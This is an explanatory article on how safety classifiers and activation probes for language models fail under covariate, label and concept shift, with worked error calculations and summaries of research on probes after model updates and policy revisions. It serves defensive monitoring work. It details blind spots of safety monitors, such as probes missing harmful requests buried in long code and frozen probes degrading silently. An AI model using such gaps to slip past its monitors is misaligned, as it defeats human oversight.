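# Safety classifiers when the relation between inputs and labels changes after deployment

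## Safety classifiers, their labels and three kinds of distribution shift

A safety classifier is a model that scores a message, an output or another model's internal state as safe or unsafe. Companies that offer large language models use these classifiers to check what users send and what the model answers, and they block or review whatever scores as unsafe. Most safety classifiers learn from labelled examples. This works as long as the messages that arrive after deployment resemble the examples and still deserve the labels they would have received when the developers collected those examples.

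Either condition can fail, and machine-learning researchers call any such change a distribution shift. If only the mix of messages changes, the classifier may receive more of the kinds of messages it gets wrong. If the correct labels change, for instance because a company has revised its content policy, the classifier keeps applying the old rule to messages that now fall under a new one. This second kind of change is called concept shift.

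### Forms of safety classifier

A traditional safety classifier, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it, is a text classifier that developers train on thousands of hand-picked examples of safe and unsafe content. The classifier never receives the policy, the written rule for which inputs count as unsafe. It learns to separate safe from unsafe content only from the examples, so a developer who changes the policy has to retrain it. Such classifiers can be small and fast. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents one that checks the user's prompt, the model's response, 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) in a single pass.

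Other developers use a language model as the guard. They give it a prompt containing moderation instructions and the text to be checked, and the model writes a verdict. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper on Polish-language classifiers, credits Llama Guard with pioneering the approach. Qwen3Guard, a later example, has the safety policy in its prompt, but the Qwen Team also fine-tuned it on more than 1.19 million labelled samples (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025), so its verdicts depend on old labels as well as on the policy text. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes this dependence as a general drawback of fine-tuned guards, which need new data and retraining whenever the policy or the domain changes.

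OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard so that developers can change a policy without retraining the model. The developer supplies a written policy when using the model, which reasons from it to a verdict, and can revise the policy by editing its text. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about every message on a platform takes too much time and computing power.

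An activation probe is a small, much cheaper classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) on the way to its answer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. They ran labelled prompts through Gemini 2.5 Flash, saved the activations at one middle layer, and fitted a logistic regression or a small neural network to predict the labels. The simplest version multiplies each token's activations by learned weights, averages the results over the prompt and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. The language model computes the activations anyway, so the only added cost is running the probe. The best probes were nearly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier, at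 less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put misuse probes into its public Gemini service.

Operators also combine these forms. Kramár and colleagues used a probe for the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide. OpenAI likewise uses small classifiers to select the content that its reasoning model reviews. Such a system still depends on old labels even if its guard reads the current policy, because a message that the small classifier confidently scores as safe never reaches the guard.

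### Where the labels come from

Developers turn a policy into labels by asking people or language models to apply it to each example. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short prompts in the Gemini study. The Qwen Team had several of its own models vote on each sample and checked the result against a small hand-labelled set. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test set, includes only examples on which at least four of five language models agreed when given the relevant safety rule.

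Labelers can disagree about whether a response is safe. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five language models label chatbot responses about drugs, weapons and banned substances. Every pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10 to 20% of the samples. The paper separates three sources of disagreement: mistakes about the task, ambiguity in the policy, and real differences in values. Its human data include clear examples of the first two. Some annotators marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although their task was to judge only the model's reply. Others marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject when they expected it to refuse, but the policy did not make clear how to label such replies.

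For this reason, the statistical treatment assigns each input a probability of being labelled "unsafe" rather than a fixed label. If that probability is 0.20 for some type of message, one in five such messages is labelled "unsafe". The filter in *BabelSafe* produces cleaner labels by discarding the contested examples, so a test set made this way probably gives little information about borderline messages, where a change of policy is most likely to matter.

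### Thresholds and measures of error

To turn a classifier's scores into decisions, the operator picks a threshold and blocks every item that scores above it. A false positive is a safe item that the system blocks, and a false negative is an unsafe item that it lets through. The error rate is the share of all items that are false positives or false negatives. Recall is the share of unsafe items that the system catches, so a recall of 0.57 means that it misses 43% of them.

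AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random unsafe item scores above a random safe one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that safe items tend to score higher. *Bielik Guard* reports an AUROC of 0.871 for one version of Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, on a test of harmful content, which means the model ranked about 87 of every 100 pairs of unsafe and safe items correctly.

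Assigning each input its more probable label gives the lowest possible error rate (Lemberger and Panico, *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, 2020). A safety classifier that follows this rule blocks an input when its probability of being unsafe exceeds 0.5. If wrongly blocking a safe message is *k* times as bad as missing an unsafe one, the best cut-off is instead *k*/(*k* + 1). Kramár and colleagues weighted errors unequally when choosing their threshold. They counted the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, because they wanted almost never to flag an ordinary user. They counted false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks less than half as heavily as missed attacks.

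### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Let X stand for the input and Y for its label. The source distribution is the joint distribution of inputs and labels from which the training data came. The deployment distribution, which the literature usually calls the target distribution, is the one that the classifier meets in use. Any joint distribution splits into two factors in two ways:

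P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The joint distribution of messages X and labels Y can be factored as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y). In the first, P(X) is the probability that a message arrives, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given that message. In the second, P(Y) gives the shares of safe and unsafe messages, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of messages within each label. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) points out that most guard models estimate P(Y|X) directly, and proposes one that instead uses P(X|Y) to choose the label that better explains the text. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, defines the three main shifts by which factor changes and which stays the same.

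In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a chat service gets many more chemistry questions during exam season, but moderators judge each question as they did before. This shift affected the simplest of the Gemini probes, which was trained only on shorter prompts. It missed 13.69% of short attack prompts, but 99.13% of the harmful requests that researchers placed in very long prompts full of program code. The added code did not make the requests less harmful, so the right label had not changed. The probe missed them because it averages over all tokens, and the code tokens outweighed the few that mattered. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "individual selection bias" for the same condition.

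In label shift the share of each label P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. A coordinated campaign might double the share of threats on a forum, with the threats and the harmless posts each looking as they always did. Here P(Y|X) moves too, since an ambiguous post is more likely to be a threat when threats are common. Lemberger and Panico derive the correction from Bayes' rule, with S for source and D for deployment:

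P_D(y|x) = w(y) P_S(y|x) / Σ w(y′) P_S(y′|x), where w(y) = P_D(y) / P_S(y)

The sum runs over both labels, so anyone who knows the old chances and the two sets of label shares can compute the new chances exactly. The Qwen Team found that label shares mattered during training. Doubling the share of safe examples, compared with using equal numbers of safe and unsafe ones, made the model more permissive and changed its labels for some borderline test messages from unsafe to safe.

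In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input should get a different label, and a change in label shares alone cannot explain the difference. For example, a forum might start banning posts that name a private person's employer. Michel gives an example in which no written rule changes. Members of a minority reclaim a slur, and a sentence that annotators from outside the group would mark as toxic is friendly among its speakers. He also describes the extreme case, in which each input's probability *p* of having a given label becomes 1 − *p*. If the inputs stayed the same, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.9 would then have an AUROC of 0.1.

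Authors differ on what else may change at the same time. Michel's definition, like Lemberger and Panico's, holds P(X) fixed. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) allows P(X) to change but doesn't require it, and also includes the appearance of entirely new classes. Allowing P(X) to change suits moderation better, because the mix of messages users send rarely stays the same while a company rewrites its rules.

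Differences between policies show up in published test scores. Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose label depends on context or on the policy in force. Its strict mode counts controversial content as unsafe, and its loose mode counts it as safe. The Qwen Team scored both modes by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are unsafe. For the middle-sized model, switching from loose to strict raised F1 from 76.3 to 90.8 on prompts from the Aegis dataset and lowered it from 82.8 to 69.5 on ToxicChat. The two datasets also contain different messages, so these scores don't isolate the effect of concept shift. Still, the opposite changes are what one would expect if Aegis's annotators had labelled borderline content unsafe and ToxicChat's had labelled it safe.

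### A running example

Suppose a service receives three types of message: A (ordinary), B (borderline) and C (plainly harmful). The classifier tells the types apart perfectly, so all its errors come from the labels. In Stage 1, the mix of messages changes. In Stage 2, the mix stays the same as in Stage 1, but the company revises its policy on borderline messages.

| Message type | Share, source | Share, Stages 1 and 2 | Chance of "unsafe", source and Stage 1 | Chance of "unsafe", Stage 2 |
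|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B (borderline) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| C (plainly harmful) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Under the source distribution only C has a chance above 0.5, so the best rule blocks C and lets A and B through. It is wrong on the unsafe messages within A and B and on the safe messages within C:

0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.012 + 0.060 + 0.005 = 0.077

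In Stage 1 the borderline messages grow from 0.3 to 0.5 of the traffic, at the expense of ordinary ones:

0.4 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.008 + 0.100 + 0.005 = 0.113

This is covariate shift. The error has risen by almost half because the service now receives more messages that are hard to judge. The rule is still the best one available, since B's chance of being unsafe remains 0.20. The overall share of unsafe messages has also risen, from 0.167 to 0.203, but this is not label shift because P(X|Y) has changed too, with B now supplying 49% of the unsafe messages, up from 36%.

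In Stage 2 the revised policy raises B's chance of "unsafe" to 0.80. The old rule still lets B through:

0.4 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.008 + 0.400 + 0.005 = 0.413

A rule that blocked B as well would be wrong only on the fifth of B that is still safe:

0.4 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.008 + 0.100 + 0.005 = 0.113

The difference of 0.300 is the avoidable loss from keeping the old rule after the labels have changed. Stage 1 had no such loss.

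The other measures change quite differently. Here, the classifier's score for each type of input is the probability that an input of that type is labelled "unsafe" in the source data, and ties count as half in the AUROC.

| Situation | Rule | Error rate | Recall | AUROC of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Block C | 0.077 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Stage 1 | Block C | 0.113 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Stage 2 | Block C | 0.413 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
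| Stage 2 | Block B and C | 0.113 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

After the policy revision, the old rule misses four in five unsafe messages, but AUROC is back at its original value. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank safe and unsafe messages, and the revision did not change the order of the types. C is still the most likely to be unsafe and A the least. The problem is the threshold, which is above B's score and should now be below it. An operator could recover the full 0.300 by lowering the threshold, but would first have to know that the probability of a B message being unsafe had changed. If a revision made some ordinary messages more likely to be unsafe than the plainly harmful ones, the ranking would also be wrong, and changing the threshold could not correct it.

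Researchers have developed three types of remedy for distribution shift. Reweighting adjusts the weight of each source example so that together the examples resemble deployment data. Feature mapping transforms the inputs so that those from source and deployment data have similar distributions. Relabelling obtains labels under the labelling rule that applies in deployment and uses them to correct or retrain the classifier.

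## When the relation between inputs and labels has really changed

To test for concept shift, take one input and compare its chance of being "unsafe" under the source distribution with its chance under the deployment distribution. If the two differ, P(Y|X) has changed for that input. The comparison only works for inputs that can occur under both distributions. It also requires a decision about what counts as the input and whose label counts as correct. Applied to six changes that can make a safety classifier fail, the test gives these verdicts:

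| Change | Is it concept shift? |
|---|---|
| A company revises its policy | Yes, for messages whose labels the revision changes |
| A word acquires a coded meaning | Yes, even if the policy stays the same |
| New annotators, or a dataset with another definition, supply the labels | Yes, if their labels now define the correct answer |
| An updated embedding model feeds a frozen classifier | No for the texts, yes for the vectors that the classifier reads |
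| A kind of harm is absent from the training data | No, because the source data contain nothing to compare it with |
| The operator moves the decision threshold | No, because only the decisions change |

### Policies, word meanings and annotators

In Stage 2 of the running example, the concept shift affected only the borderline messages. A revision that reworded the policy without changing any labels would cause no concept shift. The rules for real guard models also change. Successive releases of Llama Guard came with different lists of hazards. Shire and Kim (2026) left these releases out of their main comparison of model updates in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, because a difference between two releases could have come from the new list or the new model.

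A word can acquire a coded meaning while the policy stays the same. Suppose dealers on a forum start using "umbrella" for a banned drug. If the chance that the post "Anyone selling an umbrella?" breaks the forum's rule on drug sales rises from 0.01 to 0.40, that is concept shift. It isn't label shift, which requires P(X|Y) to stay the same, because "umbrella" now appears in a larger share of the unsafe posts. Michel lists the passage of time among the main causes of distribution shift, partly because words change their meanings, and notes that they have done so faster since the arrival of the internet.

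Hate-speech researchers use different definitions, so the same label can mean different things in different datasets (*A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification*, 2025). *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Hate Speech Detection Using a Data Augmentation Approach* (Sarwar and Murdock, 2021) describes several of these definitions. In Waseem's Twitter dataset, a tweet is hate speech if it contains a sexist or racial slur, or if it defends sexism or xenophobia. Davidson and colleagues put merely offensive tweets in a separate category and reserve "hate speech" for language that expresses hatred of a group or is meant to humiliate or insult its members. De Gibert and colleagues, who labelled posts from a white-supremacist forum, require a deliberate attack on a group because of its identity. A post that calmly defends sexism is therefore hate speech by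 Waseem's definition but probably not by De Gibert's.

*Addressing the Challenges of Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection* (2022) lists sentences of a similar type that are labeled differently in different datasets. A classifier that learns one definition and then has to apply another faces concept shift. Whether new annotators also cause concept shift depends on why their labels differ. If they read the policy more strictly and the company adopts their reading, the correct labels have changed. If they are careless, only the recorded labels have changed, and retraining on those labels would teach the classifier their mistakes. Both happen in practice. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021) attributes low agreement among experts to unclear definitions as well as to the annotators' own perspectives, and *DefVerify* (2024) cites studies that found inconsistent labels within single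 well-known datasets. Two datasets' labels may therefore differ more than their rules do.

Moving the decision threshold changes which messages the operator blocks, but not the chance that a given message is unsafe, so it is not a distribution shift. But developers also use thresholds to create labels, and moving one of those causes concept shift. In the Civil Comments dataset, each comment has a toxicity score from crowdworkers. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a cut-off of 0.5 to turn these scores into labels. With a cut-off of 0.3, a comment that scored 0.4 would change from safe to toxic.

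### Texts and vectors

The input to many safety classifiers is an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that a language model computes from the text. Developers train the classifier on vectors from one version of the language model. If they later update the model but not the classifier, the same text produces a different vector. The text's correct label stays the same, but a given vector may now come from a different text with a different correct label.

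In the running example, suppose the language model originally gave types A, B and C the vectors *a*, *b* and *c*, and an update swaps *b* and *c*. The frozen classifier still blocks *c*. That vector now comes from borderline messages, so its chance of being unsafe has fallen from 0.95 to 0.20. With the original mix of messages, the error rate rises from 0.077 to 0.347:

0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.012 + 0.240 + 0.095 = 0.347

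When a new language model replaces the one that produces the classifier's input vectors, the correct label for each message stays the same. The developer can run the old labelled messages through the new model and retrain the classifier on the resulting vectors, without collecting new labels. Retraining on the old labels would not help after a policy revision, because those labels would be out of date.

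Concept shift can also appear in the vectors when the language model stays the same, if it gives one vector to messages that deserve different labels. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give the formula. Let φ be the function that turns a text x into a vector z. Then, for a finite set of texts,

P(Y|z) = Σ P(Y|x) P(x) / Σ P(x)

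where both sums run over the texts for which φ(x) = z. This is an average over those texts, weighted by how common each one is, so it can change when the mix changes. Suppose φ gives A and B the same vector. In the source distribution, the chance that this vector is unsafe is

(0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.20) / 0.9 = 0.08

and in Stage 1 it is

(0.4 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20) / 0.9 = 0.12

The change in Stage 1 is pure covariate shift when the input is the message type, but concept shift when the input is the vector. Johansson and colleagues show that covariate shift in the original inputs is guaranteed to remain covariate shift in the vectors only if φ is invertible, meaning that no two inputs share a vector.

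Whether a dataset contains concept shift therefore depends on how the data is represented. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, found a real example in satellite images. They trained two neural networks on the same images from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 onwards. For the network trained in the standard way, most of the loss in accuracy came from a changed mix of features. For the network trained to make the old and new images look alike, most of the loss came from a changed relation between features and labels.

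### Experiments with simulated and real model updates

Sahoo and colleagues tested how far embeddings can move before a frozen classifier fails. They took 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic, computed embeddings with two Qwen language models and scaled every embedding to length 1. They trained a logistic regression on most of these embeddings, altered the test embeddings in one of three ways and scaled them back to length 1. Gaussian drift added random noise to every coordinate, directional drift added the same small vector to every embedding, and subspace drift rotated the embeddings. The size of the drift, σ, ranged from 0 to 0.15 in the main experiment.

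Without drift, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90. It fell by less than 5% for σ below 0.01, but at σ = 0.028 it was 0.4975, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy fell to 51.7% on a test set where guessing gives 50%. The classifier's mean confidence, the probability it gave to its own answers, fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. An operator monitoring average confidence would have seen only a modest decline even though the classifier had stopped working.

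All of this drift was simulated, and Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may move embeddings differently. The Gaussian drift was also much larger than they suggest. They equate σ = 0.02 with a turn of about 1°, but their formula adds noise of that size to each of 896 coordinates. The total noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60, which turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31°. The reported AUROC also collapsed under directional drift, which is puzzling. Adding the same vector to every embedding moves all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount, so it should hardly affect their ranking.

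Shire and Kim trained linear probes on one version of a language model to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the next version. In 18 tests covering 16 public updates, the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another test, the false-positive rate fell by more than 90%, and recall fell from 0.74 to 0.37.

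These updates preserved the order of the scores but changed what a given score meant. In the worst case, the share of harmful prompts above the threshold also rose, from 40% to 79%. The test set held equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, so about 98% of flagged prompts were harmful before the update and 84% after it. Shire and Kim could restore the false-positive rate in their first group of nine tests by resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts. This works because the stored prompts are still benign, but after a policy revision some of them might no longer count as benign.

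Real model updates can also worsen a frozen classifier's rankings. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that frozen probes often deteriorated after fine-tuning but rarely after quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. Quantization lowered the AUROC by a median of 0.0062 or less. None of these results suggests that a small update typically makes a frozen classifier no better than guessing.

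### Concept shift as a missing input

Adding information to the input can make concept shift disappear. If the input in Stage 2 is the message together with the policy in force, the revision doesn't change any label chance. A borderline message has a chance of 0.20 under the old policy and 0.80 under the new one, and both numbers were true all along. From this one can build a general argument that concept shift is covariate shift with a variable left out. Let C be the missing variable, such as the date, the deployer or the policy in force. The argument has three premises:

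1. C affects the label, but the classifier's input X does not include it.
2. Once X and C are both known, the chance of each label is the same in source and deployment: P_S(Y|X, C) = P_D(Y|X, C).
3. For a given X, the values of C are not equally common in source and deployment: P_S(C|X) ≠ P_D(C|X).

A classifier that cannot see C can only learn an average over its values:

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, c) P(c|X)

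By premise 2, the first factor inside the sum stays the same. By premise 3, the weights change, so the average can change. For the larger input (X, C), only the mix of inputs has changed, so this is covariate shift.

Cai and colleagues tried this remedy on census data. They trained a model to predict who was employed in West Virginia and deliberately left out education. The model was 70% accurate there but only 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. They attributed much of the loss to a change in P(Y|X). When they added education and retrained the model, still using only data from West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Including the policy in a guard model's prompt applies the same idea to moderation.

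The argument is valid, but a developer can use it only if someone recorded C. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) make this point in *When Shift Happens* about hidden variables that influence both the inputs and the outcome. Only the relation that includes the hidden variable stays constant, so a developer cannot find it in the observed data. For example, Michel notes that even human annotators can struggle to judge a message containing a reclaimed slur without knowing who wrote it, and a moderation dataset may not contain that information.

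A related variable can sometimes substitute for the missing one. Reddy and colleagues constructed data from several environments. The outcome rose with the input within each environment, but a regression on the pooled data gave the opposite slope because a hidden variable had a different average in each environment. Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs corrected the direction. In moderation, the name of the forum might serve the same purpose if different forums use a word differently.

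Recording C is still not enough if it never varied in training. If moderators applied the old policy to every source example, the source data are equally compatible with a chance of 0.20, 0.80 or anything else for borderline messages under the new policy. The general condition, which Johansson and colleagues call sufficient support, is that every input that occurs in deployment must also have some minimum probability in the source distribution. Here, the combination of "borderline" and "new policy" makes up half of the deployment data but never occurs in the source data. The usual correction for covariate shift weights each source example by its deployment probability divided by its source probability, which for this combination would mean dividing by zero.

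Even a little variation in policy would help. Suppose moderators had judged 10% of the borderline source messages under the new policy. Without a record of the policy, the developer would see an overall chance of 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.26, which is wrong for both policies. With a record, the developer could estimate 0.20 and 0.80 separately. The date alone can never help in this way, because the training data contain no future dates. Premise 2 still holds trivially for the date, since any change of rule can be described as a dependence on time. The argument therefore helps developers decide what to record and vary, but it doesn't turn an unseen policy into an ordinary case of covariate shift.

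### Harms absent from the training data

Sufficient support can also fail for the messages themselves. If the training data contain no examples of some kind of harm, the source distribution doesn't define the probability that such a message is unsafe, so that probability can't have changed. The problem is missing coverage. Tamang and colleagues would count new classes as concept shift, but when the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", a new kind of harm is a new input with an existing label.

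Cai and colleagues separate missing coverage from concept shift by comparing labels only on inputs that are reasonably common in both distributions. Let R_S(x) and R_D(x) be the classifier's expected error on input x under the source and deployment labels, and let H be a distribution over the shared inputs. The total increase in error is then the sum of three terms:

- E_H[R_S] − E_S[R_S], the part due to more frequent hard inputs among those already seen in training
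- E_H[R_D − R_S], the part due to changed labels on shared inputs
- E_D[R_D] − E_H[R_D], the part due to inputs that were rare or absent in training

They tested the method by training an employment model only on people aged 25 or under and applying it to the whole population. The model was 66% accurate, and the method correctly attributed most of the drop in accuracy to inputs that were rare or absent in training. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. In a second test, young people were merely over-represented in the training data, and reweighting the existing examples was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

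Without such a separation, missing coverage can look like concept shift. Suppose a new scam, type D, makes up 10% of the messages in the running example and replaces some of the ordinary ones. Its chance of being unsafe is 0.95 under the unchanged policy, but the classifier has never seen it and gives it the same score as an ordinary message, 0.02. An auditor who checks the messages with that score now finds that far more of them are unsafe:

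(0.5 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.95) / 0.6 = 0.175

The chance for an ordinary message is still 0.02, but the auditor might conclude that moderators have become stricter about ordinary messages. Two types of message now get the same score, so the same change is missing coverage in terms of messages and concept shift in terms of scores.

In an extreme case, missing coverage can look like a complete reversal of the labels. Suppose every harmful request in the training data is in English and every harmless one is in French, and in deployment the languages are swapped. A classifier that relies only on language will label every training request correctly and every deployment request incorrectly, although the correct label for each request has not changed. Johansson and colleagues construct a geometric version of this example. It is impossible to tell from the training data whether the classifier has learned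 the right feature, because language and the right feature both predict the labels perfectly there.

Hate-speech datasets often have gaps in coverage and also define hate speech differently. Sarwar and Murdock point out that a dataset collected by searching for anti-Muslim terms may be of little use for detecting hatred of women. They report that eight users wrote all the racist tweets in Waseem's dataset. A network trained on that dataset found only 31% of the hate speech in another Twitter dataset. The two datasets define hate speech differently, but the narrow range of authors and vocabulary could also explain much of the failure.

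Sarwar and Murdock then improved such classifiers without using any of the new dataset's labels. They extracted likely hate terms from its unlabelled posts, inserted them into templates made from negative tweets, and labelled the resulting sentences by a fixed rule. For a word-based network trained on two older Twitter datasets, adding these sentences raised the AUROC from 0.674 to 0.729 on the second Twitter dataset, and from 0.514 to 0.660 on the white-supremacist forum. A character-based network became slightly worse on the forum. Since the gains came without the new annotators' labels, missing vocabulary or too few examples probably caused at least part of the original failure.

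An operator can check for concept shift more directly by asking annotators to relabel a sample of the old training messages under the current rule. If careful annotators give the same labels as before, the rule has not changed for those messages, and the new errors must have another cause, such as a new kind of message or an updated model.

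## Why unlabelled deployment data cannot reveal the new labels

Annotators need time to relabel even a sample of messages, while unlabelled messages reach an operator in huge numbers at no extra cost. It would be convenient to learn the new labels from the unlabelled messages alone. In the running example no method can do this, because the policy revision changes the labels of borderline messages without changing which messages people send. The argument has four premises:

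1. The method receives only labelled source examples and unlabelled deployment messages.
2. Stages 1 and 2 share one source distribution and have the same mix of deployment messages.
3. The method's choice of rule depends only on the data it receives and perhaps on random numbers unconnected with the labels.
4. The best rule lets borderline messages through in Stage 1 and blocks them in Stage 2.

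The method's data have the same distribution in both stages (premises 1 and 2). The method therefore blocks borderline messages equally often in both (premise 3), so it must perform worse than the best rule in at least one of them (premise 4). More unlabelled messages would give a more precise estimate of the mix, but the mix is the same in both stages.

The argument applies to reweighting, feature mapping and training on pseudo-labels, which are labels that an existing classifier assigns and developers treat as true. Pseudo-labels add no new information because the classifier derives them from the old labels. The argument does not apply to a guard model that reads the policy, because the revised policy text is an extra input that differs between the stages.

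Ng, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* that infinitely many joint distributions of inputs and labels fit the same distribution of inputs. A method can choose among them only by assuming some connection between the source data and the deployment data.

### The cost of not knowing

Suppose a rule lets A through, blocks C, and blocks each B message with probability *q*. Its error rates are

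Stage 1: 0.008 + 0.5 × [0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*)] + 0.005 = 0.113 + 0.3*q*

Stage 2: 0.008 + 0.5 × [0.2*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*)] + 0.005 = 0.413 − 0.3*q*

The two rates add up to 0.526 whatever *q* is, so one of them is always at least 0.263. Blocking half of the borderline messages at random gives exactly 0.263 in both stages. Treating A or C differently would only add errors, so no rule can guarantee an error rate below 0.263 in both stages. Random blocking would give the same guarantee even if B's new chance of being unsafe could be anything from 0 to 1, because it is wrong on half of the B messages whatever their labels are.

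Few operators would moderate by coin toss, because it more than doubles the error in Stage 1. Operators can do better on average if they have some idea of how likely a revision is. If *p* is the probability of Stage 2, the expected error is 0.113 + 0.3*p* for letting B through and 0.413 − 0.3*p* for blocking it. Blocking B is therefore better if *p* exceeds 0.5. With *p* = 0.1, letting B through is better and has an expected error of 0.143. But operators can't estimate *p* from the unlabelled data. They need other information, such as knowing that the company has just rewritten its policy.

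### A bound with a term that nobody can compute

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a widely used limit on how badly a classifier can do after deployment. For any rule *h* from the set of rules that a learner can choose from,

ε_D(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*d* + λ

Here ε_S and ε_D are the error rates under the source and deployment distributions, and *d* measures how much the inputs differ. Any two rules disagree on some fraction of source messages and some fraction of deployment messages, and ½*d* is the largest difference between these fractions for any pair of rules. In the running example the learner can choose among eight rules, since it can block or allow each of three types. Two rules that differ only on B disagree on 30% of source messages and 50% of deployment messages. No pair has a larger difference, so ½*d* = 0.2.

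A developer can estimate such a divergence without any safety labels by training a second classifier to guess whether a message came from the source or from deployment. The better it guesses, the larger the divergence. In the example, the best classifier guesses "deployment" for every B and "source" for everything else. It is wrong on 30% of source messages and 50% of deployment messages, which gives *d* = 2 × (1 − 0.3 − 0.5) = 0.4, as before.

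The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and deployment errors that any single rule can achieve. In Stage 2, the rule with the lowest sum blocks B and C. Its source error is 0.257 and its deployment error is 0.113, so λ = 0.37. For the old rule, which blocks only C, the bound is therefore 0.077 + 0.2 + 0.37 = 0.647.

| Situation | Source error | ½*d* | λ | Bound | Actual deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
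| Stage 1, block C | 0.077 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.467 | 0.113 |
| Stage 2, block C | 0.077 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.647 | 0.413 |
| Stage 2, block B and C | 0.257 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.827 | 0.113 |

For the old rule, the bound differs between the stages only in λ, and computing λ requires deployment labels. If only B's chance of being unsafe can have changed, the unlabelled data are compatible with any λ from 0.09 to 0.43. The bound also does not help choose a rule. Since *d* and λ are the same for every rule, the rule with the lowest bound is always the one with the lowest source error. In Stage 2 that is the old rule, although blocking B as well would cut the deployment error by almost three quarters.

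With finite samples, the bound has another term for sampling error. For the example's eight rules, at 95% confidence, this term is about 0.32 with 10,000 unlabelled messages from each distribution and about 0.04 with a million. Collecting more unlabelled data therefore tightens the bound but does not change λ.

Ben-David and colleagues state that when λ is large, no learner can be expected to find a good deployment rule from source data alone. They regard a small λ as the most relevant case and expect labelling rules to differ little between domains. One of their examples is a spam filter that moves to a new user, which assumes that users generally agree about what spam is. The assumption seems reasonable for spam and for tasks such as tagging parts of speech. But a company that revises its content policy has decided that some messages should get different labels, so the assumption is false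 for those messages.

### The impossibility theorems

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which assumptions would let a learner succeed without deployment labels. They considered three: source and deployment inputs have similar distributions, some classifier available to the learner has low error on both, and the probability of each label for a given input stays the same after deployment (covariate shift). They proved that no learning algorithm without deployment labels is guaranteed to succeed when covariate shift holds with only one of the other two assumptions.

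The earlier example of requests that swap languages after deployment shows why similar inputs matter, because its training data fit both a rule based on language and a rule based on content.

A more artificial case shows why the learner also needs a rule that works on both distributions. Suppose each message has a harm score with three decimal places, and the learner can only choose a cut-off on that score. The source messages are all safe and their scores all end in an even digit, while the deployment scores all end in an odd digit. Both sets are spread evenly over the scale, so every cut-off divides them in nearly the same proportions. No score occurs in both sets, so the probability of a label given a score cannot have changed. Yet the learner would see the same data whether the deployment messages were all safe or all unsafe. If they are all unsafe, every cut-off has a combined error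 of about 1.

Real text partly shares this property, because few deployment messages repeat a training message word for word. The covariate shift assumption then implies very little unless similar messages should also get similar labels, which is why Ben-David and colleagues call it "rather weak". They also describe pairs of tasks with indistinguishable data in which reweighting the source examples greatly improves learning in one task and badly damages it in the other.

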